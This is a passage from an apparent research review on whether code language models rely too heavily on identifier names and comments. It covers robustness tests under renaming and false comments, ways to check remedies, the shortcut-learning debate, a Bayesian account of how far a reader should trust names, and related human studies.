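SemRep made individual results more stable but did not reduce the robustness drop. The reported percentages imply 108 tasks, so results changed on 12 tasks with SemRep and on 27 with the fine-tuned baseline, which was trained only on edits. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The paper's abstract reports 6.7% better robustness than the baseline, but that figure matches the relative difference in consistency between SemRep and o4-mini. SemRep's consistency was 13.9 percentage points higher than the baseline's.

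Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is only as reliable as the tests, and they suggest stronger equivalence checks. They also allow trivial rewrites, such as renaming a variable, and say it is still unclear which transformations a model learns the most from.

Another option is to reward a model for correctly predicting the outputs of programs with misleading names or false comments. Running each program gives the right answer, and a model that follows the false cue loses the reward. General training in reasoning may not be enough, since the distilled models tested on CRUXEval became far more accurate but not consistently more robust.

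### Checking a remedy

The most important check is to test the model on a kind of transformation that was absent from its training data. The tester should leave out a whole family, such as all changes to control flow, because leaving out one way of inserting comments is a weak test if the training data contains another. The results also depend on which families are chosen. Hooda and colleagues found only eight distinct transformations in the earlier studies they reviewed. A search over transformations generated by their own tool could make a fine-tuned CodeBERT rate equivalent programs as almost completely different, at an average distance of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the earlier transformations. They also report that training on the new transformations makes models that detect duplicate code more robust, but that claim needs testing on another family.

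Every robustness result should be reported with accuracy on unaltered code, because a remedy can shrink the accuracy drop on transformed code by making the model worse at the original task. As in CETBench, the test should also include small edits that change the right answer, since a model that gives the same verdict before and after a security fix isn't usefully robust. Risse and Böhme built such a test from about 13,100 vulnerable functions and their corrected versions. Their six models averaged 66% accuracy on the usual test but only 43% on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Training on the pairs raised this to 60% but lowered accuracy on the usual test to 56%. A manual check confirmed only 68 of 100 supposedly vulnerable functions, so some of the labels are wrong.

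Finally, the tester should compare the model's scores on code with informative names and code with neutral names, before and after applying the remedy. In output prediction, the two scores should be about equal afterward. In summarization or search, good names should still help, but the gap should narrow because the score with neutral names rises. When Shen and colleagues trained CodeBERT only on neutral names, the benefit of good names fell from 5.8 points to 2.7. About two-thirds of that change came from better summaries of code with neutral names, and the rest from worse summaries of code with accurate names.

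## Whether reliance on names and comments is a flaw

Researchers who try to make a model rely less on names and comments assume that it relies on them too much. Research on shortcuts in neural networks supports that assumption, while research on how people write and read code gives reasons to doubt it. The disagreement is mainly about how a good reader should use evidence that is usually but not always right.

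### The case for calling it a flaw

The misnamed function `find_max` returns 14 on `[3, 9, 2]` and would do so under any other name. A model that predicts an output of 9 is wrong because it relied on the name.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In one of its examples, a network recognized cows reliably on grass but not in other settings. In another, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

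Names are usually right, but that isn't enough to justify a model's reliance on them. Grass is also good statistical evidence of a cow, yet an image classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows is flawed. Relying on names also causes errors where a programmer most needs help, when the code doesn't match its name. If a function called `check_password` accepts any password, a reviewer who trusts the name will approve it.

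Reliance on names may also limit what a model learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that under the usual training objective for classifiers, a network tends to stop learning once it finds a simple predictor. So if a model can often guess a function's purpose from its name, training does less to make it learn to trace the function's code.

But Geirhos and colleagues also hold that a good test for shortcuts needs a well-defined intended solution, and they concede that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". For output prediction, the intended solution is obviously to follow the code, but summarization and search have no obvious intended solution. The charge of shortcut learning is therefore strongest for output prediction.

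### The case for calling it sensible

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, proposed that although programming languages allow endless variety, the programs people write are mostly simple and repetitive. They trained models to predict each token from the few before it, using ten Java projects and a collection of English texts. With the longest contexts, the average surprise per token was just under 8 bits for English, nearly the uncertainty of a choice among 256 equally likely options. For some of the Java it fell below 2 bits, less than the uncertainty of a choice among four. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that a gap of about 2 to 5 bits persists across five programming languages and three natural ones.

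Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*, attribute this to the two audiences programmers write for. An algorithmic channel specifies what the computer does, and a natural-language channel of names and comments explains the program to people. Executing code in one's head is slow, but a programmer who sees a function correctly named `quicksort` can skip most of the steps. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) had already distinguished an algorithmic channel from an explanatory one.

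A human reader infers a probable meaning $m'$ from the text $l$, which Casalnuovo and colleagues write as $p(m'\mid l)$. Strange names or an unconventional structure make the reader less likely to recover what the author meant, even if the computer does the same thing. A semantics-preserving transformation therefore preserves only one of the two channels, the one to the computer. If a model's summary changes after a misleading renaming, the model may have responded to a real change in what the text conveys to a reader.

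A reader who ignored names would also miss bugs. When code does something different from what its names and comments suggest, Casalnuovo and colleagues regard the mismatch as a strong sign that the code is confusing or defective. They cite AsDroid, a tool that compares the text in an Android app's interface with what the app does when used, such as sending a text message. A mismatch can expose malicious behaviour, but only to a reader who doesn't simply believe the text and checks it against what the app does.

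The evidence on naturalness doesn't show how often names are accurate. Hindle and colleagues removed comments before measuring how predictable code was, and a predictable name can still be wrong. They also found that a model trained on one project predicted other projects less well, so a word may not have the same meaning everywhere. Casalnuovo and colleagues propose using names and comments to decide what to test first, but only in a "non-adversarial setting".

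### How far a fallible reader should trust a name

Both positions leave out how well the reader can follow the code. Suppose, for illustration, that names describe the code correctly 98% of the time, and that a reader judges correctly 90% of the time whether a function's body matches its name.

Out of 1,000 functions, 980 have correct names and 20 have wrong ones. The reader wrongly sees a contradiction in 98 of the 980 and correctly spots 18 of the 20 wrong names. Of these 116 apparent contradictions, 98, or 84%, involve a correct name.

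If $q$ is the share of names that are right and $r$ is the reader's accuracy, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{name right}\mid\text{apparent contradiction})=\frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r)+(1-q)r}$$

| Share of names that are right | Reader 90% accurate | Reader 99% accurate | Reader 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Following the name is the better choice whenever $q$ is larger than $r$. A weak model may therefore be right to follow names when they seem to conflict with the code, but a strong model that does so as often is probably making a mistake, because a model should rely on names less as it gets better at reading code.

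This also weakens the argument from output prediction. The correct output doesn't depend on the name, but the name can reduce uncertainty about what the code does for a reader who can't follow it perfectly.

The formula assumes that the name doesn't affect how the reader interprets the code. Suppose instead that a reader tends to see what the name suggests, and so raises a false alarm for only 2% of correct names but catches only 60% of wrong ones. In 1,000 functions, this reader would raise about 20 false alarms and find 12 real contradictions, so the name is right in 62% of the apparent contradictions. This reader catches fewer wrong names than the first one, but should take the contradictions they notice more seriously.

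A less probable explanation is sometimes worth acting on. For example, a 16% chance that `check_password` doesn't check the password is reason enough to run the function.

Shen and colleagues take a similar view of their Face/Off results. They expect models to use names, and ask whether that use stays calibrated when names are missing or conflict with the code. Calibration is hard to judge from average accuracy. In their donor test, GPT-4o-mini chose the right description 99% of the time with neutral names, but with the donor's names it chose the donor's description for 24% of functions. If its accuracy with neutral names was 99% on every function, it should have relied on the code. But if all its errors were in that 24% of functions, its accuracy on them was only about 96%, and relying on names that are right 98% of the time would be reasonable.

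A tester could check whether a model's reliance on names is calibrated by giving it each function many times with neutral names and measuring how often it gets the function's behavior wrong. A calibrated model would follow misleading names mainly on the functions it often gets wrong in that test.

### Three tests of calibration

If the calculation is right, a model should rely less on names when they are visibly unreliable. A tester could check this by placing the same misnamed function in files where none, half or nearly all of the other functions have obviously wrong names. As the share of wrong names rises, a model that reads code with 90% accuracy should go from usually trusting the function's name to usually rejecting it.

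Most renaming tests present each program alone, with names that look ordinary, so the model can't tell that the tester has made them unreliable. It may therefore trust them as much as would be appropriate in normal code. The prompts in which Shen and colleagues warned the models about altered names are more informative. The warnings raised several scores under misleading names but didn't close the gap, which suggests that the models adjusted too little.

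How much a model relies on names and comments should also depend on the question it is asked. A tester could show a model a misnamed function and ask, in separate prompts, what the function returns and what its author probably wanted. The name should affect the second answer much more than the first. Existing results fit this pattern fairly well, including the small effects in Face/Off's type-inference control.

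The output-prediction test by Le and colleagues also fits, at least for contest code. They told the models to simulate each program step by step. If the models had trusted names over their own traces, misleading names should have done the most damage. Instead, all four models did better with misleading names than with look-alike strings of repeated characters, which suggest nothing but are hard to tell apart:

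| Model | Original names | Misleading names | Look-alike names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 82.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 93.8% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 97.2% | 91.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 75.5% | 56.4% |

On the ClassEval programs, whose original names were more descriptive, misleading names hurt the performance of GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder more than look-alike names did. These programs also differ from contest code in other ways, so the result for contest code may not extend to ordinary projects.

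Finally, reliance should fall when a model has time to trace the code, because tracing raises $r$. Checking the trace also helps. For a reader with 90% accuracy, finding the same contradiction in a second independent reading lowers the chance that the name is right from 84% to 38%, and finding it in a third lowers the chance to 6%. A model's second trace is rarely independent of its first, so the real effect is smaller but should go in the same direction.

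In CodeCrash, false hints about the answer reduced the accuracy of ordinary models less when they worked step by step. But the hints reduced the accuracy of the reasoning model o3-mini more at high effort than at low effort, even though it answered nearly all the unaltered questions correctly. The o3-mini result is the clearest evidence of bad calibration in these tests. A comment that states an exact return value may deserve some trust, but more careful reading should still have reduced that trust.

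### What programmers do with names

Experiments on people help show whether models use names in an unusual way. In a controlled experiment reported in *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt found that people detected defects faster when names were whole words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. Their follow-up study, *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, compares the same three styles to test whether the effect comes from a name's length or its meaning.

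In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) asked 88 Java developers to find defects in short pieces of code. Developers found defects in the code's behavior about 14% faster with longer, descriptive names than with shorter, less descriptive ones. The advantage disappeared for syntax errors, which they could find without understanding the code. Face/Off's type-inference control is a rough parallel, since names mattered little there when nearby code determined the answer.

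The style of names clearly affected the more experienced developers in that study but not the less experienced ones. This result is compatible with the idea that better readers should rely less on names, because the names in the study were accurate. An expert can gain more speed than a novice from accurate names and also be quicker to reject a false one.

Even single-letter names carry information. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021), a review of research on naming, describes a survey in which certain letters were strongly associated with particular types and meanings. Replacing `i` with `var3` therefore removes a cue, which may be one reason placeholders lowered accuracy on contest code whose names were already very short.

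Bad names and misleading code can fool people too. Avidan and Feitelson asked developers to work out what methods from real projects did, either with the original variable names or with single letters in their place. For some methods the single letters did no harm, because the original names were poor or even misleading. Wiedenbeck studied beacons, which are familiar pieces of code that suggest a program's purpose. For example, code that swaps two elements suggests sorting. Shen and colleagues cite her work as evidence that misleading beacons can give programmers a false first impression.

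Soloway and Ehrlich's 1984 experiments most closely resemble the tests on models. They asked programmers to fill in a missing piece of a program that either followed or broke common conventions. In one unconventional version, a variable called `MAX` held the smallest number seen so far, so the missing comparison had to be the reverse of what the name suggested. Advanced programmers did much better than novices on conventional programs but lost most of that advantage on unconventional ones. In the similar hidden-operator test that Ahmed and colleagues gave GraphCodeBERT, accuracy was also lower when the code took a less familiar form.

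Programmers and models both learn from code in which names are mostly helpful, and both can make mistakes when a familiar cue is misleading. This similarity doesn't show that the models' errors are acceptable, since a programmer who expected `MAX` to hold the largest number was also wrong about the program.

People and models also work under different conditions. The two naming experiments that found faster defect detection measured time, whereas most tests of models measure accuracy. A person who notices a conflict can slow down, but a model told to answer directly can't. Programmers also use documentation and tools, which Face/Off deliberately excluded. The fifty students described earlier scored almost the same with misleading names as with uninformative ones, so people don't always follow false names.

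Programmers also vary in what misleads them, whereas an attacker can find names that fool one copy of a model and reuse them against every other copy. A model that scans code from strangers may need to trust names and comments less than a team does when reading its own code.

### Whether brittleness shows a lack of understanding

A model whose answer changes when names change may still have some grasp of semantics, because it can represent what a program does and give that information too little weight. In the CodeCrash example described earlier, Qwen2.5-72B correctly counted every character in a string but then answered with the empty list that a false message suggested.

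The three possibilities predict different results. A model that can't analyze code should do badly when names are neutral, at least when it can't infer the answer from familiar patterns. A model that can analyze code but relies too heavily on names should do well with neutral names and badly with misleading ones. A calibrated model should be misled by names mainly where its own analysis of the code is unreliable. The drop in performance from original to misleading names isn't enough on its own to distinguish these possibilities.

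The answer also depends on what "understanding" means. Ahmed and colleagues discuss Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as the relation between words and what their author intended to communicate. By that definition, a model that ignored names would miss part of a program's meaning. Ahmed and colleagues test the narrower idea of computational semantics, which concerns only what the code does.

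The hidden-operator test provides some evidence that GraphCodeBERT used the right part of the program. Given only the 50 tokens after the blank, it chose the correct operator in 82.1% of the original programs in the branch-swap test. Adding the 50 tokens before the blank, which in a short method would include the method's name, raised this only to 85.1%. A programmer would also look first at the code after the blank, because the two branches come after the condition.

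Ahmed and colleagues also examined the networks' vectors for whole programs. They made two altered versions of each original, both with the branches swapped. In one, they also changed the operator to compensate, so the program behaved the same. The other kept the old operator, so its text was closer to the original but its behaviour was different. On average, the equivalent version's vector was closer to the original's, by 28% for CodeBERT and 16% for GraphCodeBERT.

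A comparison of the text alone would have given the opposite result, so the networks had detected something beyond surface similarity. Swapping the branches of a method called `isEqual` without correcting the operator makes it return false for equal numbers. The networks may have responded to this clash with the name, or simply to code that looked strange, rather than to the program's behaviour. Repeating the comparison with neutral names would help to rule out the clash as an explanation.

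Other researchers use probing, training a small classifier to read a property of the code, such as a variable's type, from a model's internal activations. Ahmed and colleagues describe earlier probes for surface, syntactic, structural and semantic information. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to answer. The classifier may also have learned to compute the property itself.

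An intervention can test whether the model uses the information. Suppose a function named `find_max` actually sums its list, and a model answers 9 for `[3, 9, 2]` but 14 when the same function has neutral names. A researcher could rerun the misnamed version, replacing only the activations at the positions of the names with those from the neutral version and holding the activations for the rest of the loop fixed. If the answer changed to 14, the loop's activations must have contained enough information to find the sum, and the names had overridden it. If the answer stayed at 9, the misleading names might already have changed how the model represented the loop, or the model might have carried the wrong answer forward from elsewhere.

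Stable answers need the same scrutiny as unstable ones. A model that calls every pair of programs equivalent is perfectly stable under semantics-preserving changes, even though it ignores what the programs do. Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology against crediting a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its behaviour. But they don't take shortcuts as proof that networks can't acquire high-level abilities. A large robustness drop is good evidence that the original score overstated how well a model follows code, but much weaker evidence that the model can't follow code at all.
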